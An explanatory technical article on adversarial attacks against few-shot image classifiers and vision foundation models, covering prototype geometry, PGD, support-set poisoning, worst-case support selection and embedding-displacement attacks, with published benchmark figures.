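# Probing Few-Shot Learners by Attacking Their Embeddings

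## Few-shot learners, embeddings and adversarial attacks

Few-shot learning means classifying inputs into new categories from only a handful of labelled examples of each. It is used where labels are costly or examples are scarce. *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers* (Bertinetto, Torr and colleagues, 2018) gives drug discovery and rare animal species as cases, and *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* (Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, 2022) mentions glaucoma and skin lesions. A large network retrained on five photographs would overfit badly, so most few-shot learners have two parts. An encoder, trained beforehand on plentiful data, turns each input into a list of numbers called its embedding. A much smaller rule, the head, then classifies new inputs by comparing their embeddings with those of the labelled examples.

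This arrangement depends heavily on the embeddings staying in the right places. An adversarial attack makes a small, deliberate change to an image, often too slight for a person to notice, that causes the classifier to misclassify it. Researchers study such attacks partly for security, but can also use them to test a model. An adversarial probe is an attack that a researcher runs to find out where and how easily a model fails.

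### One task from start to finish

An N-way K-shot task has N classes and K labelled examples of each. Mini-ImageNet, for example, is a benchmark of 100 image classes with 600 colour images each, usually split into 64 classes for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. For a 5-way 5-shot task, the experimenter draws five of the 20 test classes at random and five images from each. These 25 labelled images form the support set. Another 15 images from each class, 75 in all, are the queries, whose labels the experimenter holds back for scoring. The support set and queries together make up an episode of 100 images. The encoder was not trained on any of the five classes.

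Each image measures 84 by 84 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so 21,168 numbers enter the encoder. In the network of Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, four convolutional blocks reduce them to an embedding f(x) of 1,600 numbers. The head is about as simple as a head can be. It averages the five support embeddings of each class k into a prototype:

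cₖ = (1/5) Σ f(xᵢ), summed over the five support images xᵢ of class k

For a query x it computes dₖ, the squared Euclidean distance from f(x) to each prototype, and turns the five distances into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(−dₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ)

If the distances for one query are 4, 6, 7, 9 and 9, the nearest class has a probability of about 83% and the next nearest about 11%, so the head predicts the nearest. Over 600 test episodes, Snell and colleagues measured accuracies of 68.2% on 5-way 5-shot tasks and 49.4% on 5-way 1-shot tasks, where guessing would give 20%.

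The encoder usually learns from episodes too, in a process called meta-training. Each step draws a task from the training classes and fits the head to its support set (the inner loop). It then computes the loss on the queries and adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce it (the outer loop). Training tasks can differ in size from test tasks. Snell and colleagues trained on 20-way episodes for their 5-way 5-shot test, and suggested that the harder task forces the encoder to make finer distinctions in the embedding space.

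Three other benchmarks are common in this literature. Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each, and by 2018 it was becoming too easy. CIFAR-FS, which Bertinetto and colleagues introduced, rearranges the 32-by-32-pixel images of the CIFAR-100 dataset into few-shot tasks. Meta-Dataset tests whether a learner can handle new tasks that look little like earlier ones. It draws its tasks from very different image datasets, with support sets of up to 500 images.

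### What each kind of learner adapts

Few-shot learners differ most in how much of the model changes from task to task. *Fast and Flexible Multi-Task Classification Using Conditional Neural Adaptive Processes* (Requeima, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a trade-off. A learner that adapts only its head may underfit when tasks vary widely, while one that adapts every parameter takes more compute to run and may overfit a small support set. How much the model adapts also determines which parts of it an attacker can influence by tampering with the support images.

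In a prototypical network, the support set determines the class means and nothing else. The encoder treats every task alike.

R2-D2, the method of Bertinetto and colleagues, also keeps its encoder fixed within a task, but it fits a new last linear layer by ridge regression. Let X hold the support embeddings, one per row, and let Y mark the class of each row with a 1 in the matching column. The weights are then

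W = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹Y

where λ penalises large weights. The form is convenient because the matrix to invert has only as many rows as there are support images. That is 25 in the task above, although R2-D2's mini-ImageNet embeddings have 72,576 numbers each. Since the solution is a formula, the outer loop can send gradients through it to train the encoder.

MetaOptNet replaces ridge regression with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier trained to score each support example higher for its own class than for any other by a set margin. Lee, Maji and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization*, argue that such a linear classifier draws better boundaries because it also learns from the examples of the other classes, and that nearest-neighbour methods cannot discount noisy features. The fitting problem is convex and has a single optimum, so the outer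 loop can differentiate through the solution without backpropagating through the solver's steps.

Published accuracies may overstate how much the better head contributes. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019) measured 78.1% for MetaOptNet and 73.0% for R2-D2 on 5-shot mini-ImageNet. MetaOptNet's accuracy fell to 73.2% when they put its head on R2-D2's smaller encoder, so nearly all of the gap came from the encoder.

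Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), from Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, adapts the whole network. Starting from shared weights θ, it takes one or a few gradient steps on the support loss L:

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ)

The outer loop optimizes θ so that these few steps lead to a low loss on the queries, which requires differentiating through the gradient steps. Here the support images change both the embeddings and the rule that compares them.

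Conditional Neural Adaptive Processes (CNAPs), the method of Requeima and colleagues, lie in between. A separate adaptation network takes the support set and outputs parameters for the classifier in a single forward pass, with no gradient steps at test time. These parameters are the weights of the last layer and, for each feature map inside the encoder, a scale γ and a shift β that turn a feature f into γf + β. The scales and shifts, called FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation) parameters, make up less than 0.7% of the model's parameters, yet they let one encoder work on very different datasets. Researchers call such learners amortised because training the adaptation network once replaces a separate optimisation for every task.

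Simple CNAPS, a later version of CNAPS, drops the generated last layer. *Towards Task Sampler Learning for Meta-Learning* (2023) describes it as classifying by Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to directions in which a class's embeddings vary widely. The variant that Oldewage and colleagues attacked combines the adaptive encoder with Euclidean distance to the prototypes.

By 2026 much few-shot classification no longer involved meta-training. The usual method freezes a foundation model, an encoder that someone else has trained on a vast general collection of images, and fits a simple head to the support set. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026) does this with PE-Core-L, an encoder trained on images and text together. The head is a logistic regression that counts the embedding of each class's name as an extra labelled example.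 Averaged over 11 datasets, it reached 87.1% with one image per class and 91.4% with 16. The same head on CLIP, an older image-text model, reached 71.1% and 81.4%. PE-Core-L scored 83.8% from the class names alone, so the encoder accounts for most of the result. *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes* (2026) cites earlier evidence that even the bare prototype rule, a nearest-centroid classifier, often beats more complex meta-learning when applied to a frozen encoder.

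These figures are not directly comparable with the mini-ImageNet ones, because the older protocol excludes the test classes from the encoder's training. With a foundation model, the classes are new to the head, but the encoder may have been trained on them. Bensaid and colleagues acknowledge that similarity between pretraining and test images can inflate such scores.

They call their head a "probe", a word with two meanings in this field. A linear probe is a small classifier trained on frozen embeddings, often to see whether a simple boundary can separate the classes. It doesn't change the images. An adversarial probe changes the images or the features and measures how much they can change before the prediction does. Embeddings that do very well with a linear probe can still do very badly with an adversarial one.

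### Perturbations, budgets and PGD

To attack an image x with true label y, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that maximizes the classifier's loss on x + δ while staying within a budget ε. Most work on few-shot learners measures δ in the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the change to each colour value separately, and the most common budget is 8/255. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker can raise or lower each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. The attacker can change any number of values at once, including all 21,168 in a mini-ImageNet image.

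An attack budget is only meaningful if it is small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker allowed to shift each pixel value by more than half the range can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier could label.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues established. Its update is

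xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

and it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Run the current image xₜ through the model and compute the loss L for the true label.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value, which gives the direction in which a small change to that value would raise the loss.
4. Move every value by a fixed step α in that direction. The sign function discards the size of the gradient, because under a per-pixel limit the attacker saves nothing by moving one value less than another.
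5. Apply the projection Π, which pulls any value that has left the budget back to its edge.
6. Repeat for a set number of steps, or stop once the model gives a wrong answer.

With a budget of 8 levels, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 levels, taking 7 steps in training and 20 in their hardest test. If the mid-grey value of 128 gets a random start at 131 and the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 133, 135 and then 137, and the projection returns it to 136. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step case, which starts from the original image and moves by the full ε.

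Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered queries that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given attack. Reports of robust accuracy need to specify the attack, because a longer search finds more failures. One of Mądry and colleagues' networks, trained to resist attack on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, but its robust accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper estimate, which a stronger attack may lower. It can also fall below the level of guessing, because the attacker chooses a separate perturbation for each image. In Goldblum and colleagues' tests, ordinary few-shot learners dropped to 0.00% on 5-way tasks.

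### Where an attack enters and what the attacker knows

An ordinary classifier offers an attacker one input at test time. A few-shot learner also takes in labelled examples. Write g(S) for whatever the learner computes from the support set S (prototypes, a linear layer, a full set of weights) and f(x, g(S)) for its prediction on a query x. A query attack perturbs one image after the learner has adapted:

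maximise L(f(x + δ, g(S)), y) over δ

Only that image's prediction changes. The security literature calls this evasion. A support attack perturbs the labelled images and leaves their labels as they were:

maximise L(f(x, g(S + δ)), y) over δ, taken over a set of queries

This is a form of data poisoning that happens when the learner adapts to a new task, after meta-training has ended. It can spoil every prediction the learner makes afterwards. The attacker can still use PGD, but the gradient has to pass back through the adaptation step g as well as the encoder. Oldewage and colleagues compute the perturbation on one set of queries, called the seed query set, and test it on queries the attack never used.

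An attacker can also work without a task. A label-free feature attack adds a perturbation δ to an input image x to move its embedding as far as possible, maximising ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, where f is the encoder alone.

A direct feature perturbation alters the activations inside the network instead of the image. An outside attacker would rarely have the access this requires, and there may be no image within a pixel budget that produces the altered activations. The method is mostly useful for diagnosis, since it can locate the layer where a small shift in the activations is enough to change the prediction.

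Results also depend on how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and can compute exact gradients. For a query attack on a few-shot learner, the attacker also needs the support set, because g(S) fixes the boundaries between classes. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model, the surrogate, and uses it against another, the target, whose internals remain hidden. How well this works depends on how similar the two models are. On the CIFAR-10 network described above, a 7-step white-box attack reduced accuracy to 50.0%. Perturbations computed on a separately trained copy of that network reduced it to 64.2%, and perturbations from a copy trained only on unaltered images reduced it to 86.0%, barely below the accuracy on unaltered images. A high score against transferred attacks alone is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because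 the surrogate may have been a poor match for the target.

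## How far an embedding must move to change a prediction

A prototypical network changes its prediction when the query's embedding is closer to another class's prototype than to the prototype of the class first predicted. An attacker can cause this by moving the query's embedding or the prototypes, and simple geometry gives the distance needed in each case. The size of the image change needed to produce that movement depends on the encoder and is much harder to calculate.

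### The margin of a prototype classifier

Take a query embedding z that lies closer to prototype c₁ than to prototype c₂. The prediction depends on the sign of

g(z) = ‖z − c₂‖² − ‖z − c₁‖²

Multiplying this out produces a ‖z‖² in each term, and the two cancel:

g(z) = 2(c₁ − c₂)·z + ‖c₂‖² − ‖c₁‖²

Snell and colleagues used this expansion to show that the prototype rule is a linear classifier. The boundary, where g(z) = 0, is therefore flat. It crosses the segment between the two prototypes at its midpoint and at a right angle. Moving the query straight towards the boundary lowers g by 2‖c₁ − c₂‖ per unit of distance, so the distance to the boundary, called the margin, is

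m = (‖z − c₂‖² − ‖z − c₁‖²) / (2‖c₁ − c₂‖)

*Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the same formula for any classifier that picks the nearest prototype by Euclidean distance.

Suppose c₁ = (0,0), c₂ = (4,0) and the query is z = (1,0). The query is 1 away from c₁ and 3 away from c₂, so m = (9 − 1)/8 = 1. The boundary is the vertical line through (2,0), so the query must move more than 1 to cross it.

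With more classes, the attacker computes a margin for each wrong class and targets the class with the smallest. The nearest wrong prototype doesn't always have the nearest boundary. A third prototype at (−1.5, 0) would be 2.5 from the query, closer than c₂, but its boundary with c₁ would be 1.75 away, farther than the boundary between c₁ and c₂.

Many robustness guarantees use a simpler quantity, half the difference between the two distances. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, call it the hypothesis margin. Voráček and Hein prove that it is never larger than m. It equals m when the query lies on the segment between the prototypes. In the example, both are 1. For a query at (1,3), m is still 1 but the hypothesis margin is about 0.54.

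### Moving the prototypes instead

If the query stays at (1,0) and the attacker alters the support set instead, c₁ must end up more than 3 from the query, because c₂ is 3 away. c₁ starts at a distance of 1, so it must move more than 2 directly away from the query, to just beyond (−2,0). The boundary moves half as far, from (2,0) to (1,0), and every other query it passes also changes class.

The prototype is the mean of its K support embeddings, so moving one of them by a distance Δ moves the prototype by only Δ/K. In a five-shot task, an attacker must therefore move one embedding by more than 10, or all five by more than 2 each, to change the prediction. If the attacker alters one embedding in each class, c₁ can move away from the query while c₂ moves toward it. Each prototype then has to move by more than 1, and each altered embedding by more than 5.

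| What the attacker moves | 1-shot | 5-shot | 10-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One example of the query's class | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| One example in each of the two classes | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Every example of the query's class | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Every example of both classes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*The distance that each moved embedding must exceed, for the query at (1,0).*

Extra shots thus help against an attacker who can move only a few support examples, but not against one who can move them all. When a query is off the line between the prototypes, its prediction can even be easier to flip by moving the prototypes than by moving the query. For the query at (1,3), the attacker must move the query by more than 1, but moving both prototypes by slightly more than 0.54 each is enough. The attacker moves the nearer prototype directly away from the query and the other directly towards it,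 so the threshold is exactly half the difference between the query's distances to the two prototypes.

### From embedding distance to pixel distance

Most attackers can change only the image, and optimised support attacks search for image changes that produce shifts like these. For a small image change δ, the encoder f behaves almost linearly:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ

The matrix J, called the Jacobian, records how quickly each number in the embedding changes with each colour value. For the mini-ImageNet network described earlier it has 1,600 rows and 21,168 columns. Let n be the direction that leads straight to the boundary. With a budget of ε per colour value, the attacker changes every value by ε in whichever direction helps, and moves the embedding towards the boundary by about

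ε‖Jᵀn‖₁

which is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes along n.

A small pixel change can have a large effect mainly because the contributions of all the colour values add up. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1 and each has a slope of either 0.002 or −0.002. With a budget of 8/255, changing one value moves the embedding by about 0.00006. If the attacker chooses the right sign for all 21,168 changes, the total is 1.33, enough to cross a margin of 1. Random noise of the same size would typically move the embedding by about 0.01 in that direction, because most of the contributions cancel. The slopes are invented, but the example shows why a model that tolerates noise may still fail under attack.

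Depth adds to the problem because each layer can amplify the differences that the previous layer passes on. Ten layers that each double a difference would multiply it by 1,024. *Off the Rails*, a 2026 analysis of attacks on driving planners, argues that this makes modern encoders very sensitive, and that a budget of 8/255 can cause feature changes orders of magnitude larger than the pixel change. However, part of that ratio comes from measuring the two changes differently, since it compares the combined change in all the features with the largest change in any single pixel value.

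*Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) reports that three widely used image encoders, CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE, are far more sensitive in a few directions than in others, as measured by their Jacobians. An attacker can find those directions by following the gradient, while a random perturbation mostly misses them.

The Jacobian describes only very small changes. In *Beyond Local Linearity*, Szymkowiak, Pałubicki and Adamczewski (2026) tested its predictions on larger ones by perturbing images in random directions and measuring the ratio of the embedding's squared movement to the linear prediction. In every trained encoder they examined, the ratio was close to 1 for small perturbations, rose above 1 as they grew, and then fell again. Untrained networks showed no such peak. Training on attacked images reduced the squared movement predicted by the Jacobian by a factor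 of about 2,000, or roughly 45 in distance. These results are averages over random directions, so they don't measure how far an attacker could move the embedding.

For a guarantee, the encoder needs a limit on its stretching in every direction. A local Lipschitz constant L around an image x is a number such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

for the images y under consideration. Khan and colleagues prove that if the head tolerates any embedding change up to m, the whole model tolerates any image change up to m/L. The proof takes one line, since an image change of m/L can move the embedding by at most m.

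With m = 1 and L = 5, every image change of Euclidean length up to 0.2 is safe. A budget of 8/255 on each of 21,168 values allows a length of up to 4.56, so a guarantee for the whole budget would need L below about 0.22. A larger L doesn't prove that an attack exists, because the direction of greatest stretch may not lead to the boundary.

A large margin therefore means little without a limit on L. Multiplying every embedding by ten makes both the margin and L ten times larger, so the model is no harder to attack. Khan and colleagues point out that an unconstrained encoder can turn an arbitrarily small image change into an arbitrarily large embedding change, which removes any guarantee the margin offered. L is also difficult to measure. They cite a proof that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so no known method is efficient in general. The average stretch under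 random noise gives only a lower bound. Networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant address this problem directly.

The calculation is much easier when the encoder is just a matrix A. The boundary is then flat in image space too, and replacing the denominator of the margin formula with 2‖Aᵀ(c₁ − c₂)‖ gives the distance in pixels. *Towards Certified Robustness of Distance Metric Learning* (2020) uses this kind of setting, defining the boundary in feature space and measuring the margin in the input. Its training method penalises small input margins, particularly for hard examples near a boundary. With a deep encoder, the boundary in image space is curved and there is no such formula for the distance.

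### Cosine and ridge-regression heads

A head that uses cosine similarity compares the directions of embeddings and ignores their lengths. The example above doesn't carry over, because c₁ lies at the origin and has no direction. Suppose instead that the two prototypes point at 0° and 60° and the query at 15°. The boundary is at 30°, so the query must turn by more than 15° to change the prediction. If its embedding has length r, the shortest move that does this is about 0.26r.

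Normalising can also limit the effect of one support example. Suppose the head scales five support embeddings to length 1 before averaging them, and four of the scaled embeddings are identical. The fifth can turn the prototype by at most about 14°, but the first prototype would have to turn by more than 30° to change the query's prediction. If the head averages the embeddings before normalising, one very long embedding can dominate the mean.

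CLIP-style heads multiply the cosine similarity by a scale factor α. *How Much Data Is Enough?* (2025) shows that each class score has a Lipschitz constant of α with respect to the embedding of the class name. A larger α makes the probabilities more extreme but doesn't change which class scores highest. The Lipschitz constant limits the head's sensitivity, but a small pixel change can still sharply change the direction of the image embedding that the encoder produces.

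Whether cosine or Euclidean distance gives better accuracy on unaltered inputs depends on the data. In *Training neural audio classifiers with few data* (2018), cosine prototypes were about 5% more accurate with 20 or more examples on one sound dataset, while Euclidean prototypes were clearly better with more than ten examples on another.

A ridge-regression head, as in R2-D2, also has flat boundaries. If w₁ and w₂ are the weight vectors of two classes and the query currently belongs to the first, the margin is

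m = z·(w₁ − w₂) / ‖w₁ − w₂‖

The 1/K rule no longer holds on the support side, because every support embedding enters the matrix inverse that determines the weights. Suppose class 1 has five examples at (1,0), class 2 has five at (0,1), the query is at (1, 0.5) and λ = 1. Both heads choose class 1. If an attacker pushes one class-1 example outwards along the first axis, the prototype head switches once the example has moved more than 5. The ridge head switches after about 2.7, because the fit depends on squared embeddings, which gives distant examples disproportionate influence. These distances depend on the layout of the embeddings.

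For a support vector machine with two classes and one example of each, the boundary with the widest margin is again the perpendicular bisector, so the prototype calculation applies unchanged.

### Failures with unaltered support images

The same geometry can go wrong without an attacker. In a one-shot task the prototype is a single embedding. If an ordinary image of the first class happens to have its embedding at (−2.1, 0) instead of (0,0), the query at (1,0) goes to the wrong class. Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021), in *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, looked for such cases on CIFAR-FS, mini-ImageNet and FC100, another rearrangement of CIFAR-100 with less overlap in meaning between training and test classes. In each five-way task they set aside 400 images per class as possible support examples and 200 as queries, then searched as follows:

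1. Pick a random support image for each class.
2. For the first class, try all 400 candidates while leaving the other classes' images alone. Let the learner adapt to each support set, measure its accuracy on the queries, and keep the candidate that gives the lowest accuracy.
3. Do the same for each of the other classes in turn.
4. Repeat the whole round, three times in all.

With several shots, the search replaces one example at a time in the same way. To find the best support set instead, it keeps the examples that give the highest accuracy. A one-shot task has about ten trillion possible support sets and each round tries 2,000, so the search may miss the worst one. It still lowers accuracy quickly. In one CIFAR-FS task, choosing the worst "snail" reduced accuracy to 53.8%, choosing the worst "red pepper" reduced it to 37%, and by the end of the first round it was 2.9%.

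Agarwal and colleagues ran the search on MAML, the related Meta-Curvature, prototypical networks, R2-D2, and MetaOptNet with two different heads. They averaged over 500 tasks for one shot and 100 tasks for five and ten shots. This table gives the worst, average and best accuracies for four of the learners on CIFAR-FS, where random guessing would score 20%.

| Learner | 1-shot | 5-shot | 10-shot |
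|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 5.9 / 56.5 / 80.0% | 13.9 / 70.5 / 85.2% | 26.3 / 70.9 / 85.8% |
| Prototypical network | 5.1 / 63.8 / 84.9% | 18.3 / 80.1 / 90.4% | 27.3 / 83.0 / 91.4% |
| R2-D2 | 6.1 / 68.9 / 86.6% | 14.7 / 82.3 / 92.3% | 29.3 / 85.7 / 93.4% |
| MetaOptNet (SVM) | 5.3 / 70.8 / 87.7% | 14.9 / 84.0 / 93.4% | 22.2 / 87.1 / 93.6% |

The other two datasets gave similar results. Across all six learners and all three datasets, the worst one-shot accuracy was between 4.5% and 7.3%. With ten shots, it was between 8.4% and 12.0% on FC100 and between 9.7% and 20.9% on mini-ImageNet. Adapting the whole network was not clearly better than adapting only the last layer.

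Using ten shots helps less than one might expect because the search chooses all ten examples. Averaging reduces the influence of one odd example when the other nine are typical, but the search can pick ten that all deviate in the same direction.

The bad examples were correctly labelled, and most looked to Agarwal and colleagues like normal members of their classes. The encoder had also separated the classes well, but one example of each was too little to locate the boundary. In one test task, a linear classifier fitted to all 400 candidates per class reached 94.3% accuracy, while the worst choice of one example per class gave 2.9%.

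Agarwal and colleagues argue that reliable few-shot learning needs wider gaps between classes and tighter clusters within them than ordinary classification does. They support this with a theorem about two spherical Gaussian clusters in d dimensions. If each cluster's centre is more than d standard deviations from the midpoint, a boundary drawn between one random point from each cluster will very probably make few errors. The theorem doesn't show that such a large gap is necessary. In MetaOptNet's 2,560-dimensional embeddings, a random point lies only about 51 standard deviations from its cluster's centre, so a much smaller gap may be enough. The theorem also applies to random draws, whereas the search deliberately picks bad ones.

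They then tried adversarial training, using the search to choose the worst support examples during meta-training instead of random ones. This worked only on the training classes. For MetaOptNet with the SVM head on CIFAR-FS, worst-case one-shot accuracy rose from 9.7% to 93.5% on training tasks but fell from 5.3% to 5.0% on test tasks. R2-D2 improved from 13.8% to 46.3% on training tasks but only from 6.1% to 6.8% on test tasks. The encoder had learned to cluster the training classes tightly, but it did not do the same for new classes.

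These results don't show how likely someone is to draw a bad support set by accident. In one task, 3,335 of the 3,991 sets the search tried gave less than 50% accuracy, but the search was designed to find bad sets, so a random draw would do much better. The high average accuracies also suggest that very bad draws are uncommon.

Later studies mostly measure how much performance varies across randomly drawn support sets. *Few-Shot Contrastive Adaptation for Audio Abuse Detection in Low-Resource Indic Languages* (2026) drew five random support sets at each size and found a standard deviation of only 0.8 to 1.2 points in macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights all classes equally. *FSDAM* (2025), which predicts where drivers look, concludes from three random draws that its method is insensitive to the choice of examples. So few draws can't support a claim about the worst case. If one support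 set in 10,000 were disastrous, five draws would miss it 99.95% of the time.

Some tasks seem less sensitive to the choice of examples. *Training-free Task Classification for Multi-Task Model Merging* (2026) describes a method that identifies which task an input belongs to. Its results varied with a single example but were stable with eight, and accuracy stayed above 90% even with examples chosen far from the class centre. Using such examples is a harder test than random sampling, but it is not a search for the worst set. Language models that receive their examples in a prompt can vary much more. In *On the Difficulty of Selecting Few-Shot Examples for Effective LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025), one model given random examples found 42% of the vulnerabilities in one dataset on average, with a standard deviation of 37 points.

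Choosing the support set carefully can also improve results. *Active few-shot segmentation by reinforcing data selection* (2026) selected support images for outlining anatomical structures in medical scans, and obtained better overlap with the correct outlines than methods that score each image separately, which sometimes picked several similar images. Results depended on how well the examples complemented one another, which fits the geometry, since a prototype depends on the positions of all its examples.

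## Attacks on the query image

A query attack alters an image that the learner has to classify and leaves the support set unchanged. Attacks differ in how much the attacker must know. An attacker who runs PGD on the adapted learner needs the encoder, the head, the support set and the correct label. An attacker who displaces the embedding needs only the encoder and the image. One who uses a universal perturbation doesn't even need the image, because the same perturbation is added to every query.

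### PGD on the adapted learner

The best-informed attacker waits until the learner has adapted to its support set, then runs PGD on the adapted model's loss. Goldblum and colleagues attacked prototypical networks, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet this way, none of them adversarially trained. They allowed each colour value to change by up to 8/255 and took 20 steps of 2/255. The table gives clean accuracy on 5-way tasks and, in the last column, accuracy under attack.

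| Learner | Mini-ImageNet, 1-shot | Mini-ImageNet, 5-shot | CIFAR-FS, 1-shot | CIFAR-FS, 5-shot | All four, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 43.26% | 70.23% | 59.56% | 79.66% | 0.00% |
| R2-D2 | 55.22% | 73.02% | 68.36% | 82.81% | 0.00% |
| MetaOptNet | 60.65% | 78.12% | 70.99% | 84.11% | 0.00% |

Each figure comes from 150,000 queries, so 0.00% means at most seven correct answers. Going from one shot to five raised clean accuracy by 13 to 27 points but did not measurably improve accuracy under attack. This fits the geometry of the prototype classifier, where extra support examples didn't change how far the query had to move.

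MetaOptNet failed even though its support vector machine uses the boundary with the widest margin, which might have made it more robust. Goldblum and colleagues conclude from this that a robust fitting rule is not enough when the encoder had ordinary training.

MAML adapts the whole network, so it could in principle make its encoder more robust while learning the new task. Goldblum and colleagues tried this by attacking the support images with 7-step PGD during adaptation, so the network learned from the attacked versions. On 5-shot mini-ImageNet, accuracy under attack rose from 0.03% to 1.55%, while clean accuracy fell from 60.3% to 32.5%. With one shot, accuracy under attack rose from 0.03% to 0.20%.

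Omniglot was a partial exception, so the collapse to zero depends on the images as well as the learner. An ordinary MAML model still classified 82.3% of attacked characters correctly in the 5-shot setting and 68.5% with one shot. Adapting to attacked support images raised these figures to 87.9% and 74.7%. Goldblum and colleagues describe Omniglot as an easier dataset. The high contrast between pen strokes and background probably helps too, because a change of eight brightness levels is small by comparison.

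This attack needs more information than many real attackers would have. An attacker who lacks the correct label can usually substitute the learner's prediction on the unaltered image. The support set is harder to obtain, because it may consist of a company's private photographs.

### Displacing the embedding without a label

Many applications now share a few public encoders, so an attacker can download the encoder even when the head and the labelled examples are private. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attack the embedding directly. For an image x and encoder f, their attack searches for the perturbation δ that solves

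minimise cos(f(x + δ) − μ, f(x) − μ) over δ, within the budget

Here μ is the average embedding of a set of training images. If an encoder places all its embeddings far from the origin in roughly the same direction, even unrelated images will have a high cosine similarity. Subtracting μ moves the origin to the middle of the embeddings. This made little difference, lowering accuracy under attack from 9.2% to 6.2% for the encoder MAE and by half a percentage point or less for three others.

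PGD can solve this problem directly, using the cosine similarity in place of the classifier's loss. The gradient is zero at the original image, because the similarity there is at its maximum of 1, but a tiny random change to the image is enough to start the search.

Pulfer and colleagues capped the change to each colour value at 8/255 and ran 50 steps. To compare attacks fairly, they also fixed the overall distortion at the equivalent of a root-mean-square change of about 2.6 brightness levels, or 1% of the range. The encoders they attacked are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and compute a vector for each patch (a patch token) and one for the whole image (the class token). The attack can displace either kind of token.

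The table shows results for the smallest version of DINOv2 on PascalVOC, a set of everyday photographs. Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, and its score is the average overlap between the predicted and correct regions. The last two attacks work by increasing the loss on one task, so they need that task's head.

| Attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 81.4% |
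| Displace the class token | 7.9% | 19.2% |
| Displace the patch tokens | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| Climb the classification loss | 0.0% | 19.8% |
| Climb the segmentation loss | 40.6% | 9.2% |

Each task-specific attack did the most damage to its own task, but the segmentation attack left 40.6% of classifications correct. Displacing the patch tokens did nearly as much damage as the best attack on each task, without using either task's head. Ordinary edits did much less damage to the same classifier. Its accuracy stayed above 88% after blurring, compression, rotation and doubled brightness, and the worst edit, flipping the image upside down, left it at 87.9%.

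Performance also fell sharply on other tasks. In image retrieval, where the system must find other photographs of the same building, mean average precision on the easiest queries fell from 82.1% to 0.6% with the smallest DINOv2 model and from 85.2% to 7.4% with the largest. CLIP's accuracy at matching images to class names fell from 56.0% to 0.03%.

The attack works best on the encoder's final output. Pulfer and colleagues reduced PascalVOC accuracy to 7.5% by displacing the class token in the last of twelve layers. Displacing it in the third layer reduced accuracy to 27.1%, but displacing it in the sixth left accuracy at 91.1%. They do not explain why the attack is weak in the middle layers.

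Pulfer and colleagues trained their classification and segmentation heads on full training sets, so they did not test few-shot learners. But a few-shot head on the same frozen encoder would receive the same displaced embeddings. Displacement doesn't guarantee an error, because an embedding can move a long way parallel to a boundary without crossing it. These displacements were very large, however. The attack on the last layer's class token left a cosine similarity of −0.8 between the original and attacked tokens, an angle of about 143°. A query embedding that starts within 40° of its prototype and rotates by 143° ends up more than 100° away from it.

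*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) targets attention as well as the embedding. A transformer uses attention to mix information between patches, and the attention weights form a matrix with an entry for every pair of patches. The attack pushes the embedding away from its original position and reduces the overlap between the original and attacked attention matrices in the last layer. Weights that were high become low, and because each row must add up to 1, the lost weight goes to patches that mattered less before.

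Whether attacking the embedding or attention works better depends on the task. With a budget of 2/255, attacking the embedding alone changed 97.9% of one vision transformer's classifications, compared with 86.4% for attention alone and 98.4% for both together. PGD with access to the labels changed 99.9%. For depth estimation with the smallest DINOv2, attacking attention worked slightly better. At 8/255 it raised the error from 0.49 to 1.50, while attacking the embedding raised it to 1.44. An attack designed for depth raised it to 2.60. Silva and colleagues suggest that pixel-level tasks depend more on relations between patches, while classification depends on the representation of the whole image. Attacking attention as well would therefore add little against a prototype head, which compares whole-image embeddings.

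Both attacks are much weaker against an encoder the attacker doesn't have. Pulfer and colleagues found that transfer across 18 encoders was rare and inconsistent. It was more likely between different sizes of the same model, but often failed there too. Silva and colleagues computed their combined attack on CLIP and tried it on three other image-text models, where it prevented the correct caption from ranking first for only 2.4% to 6.4% of images.

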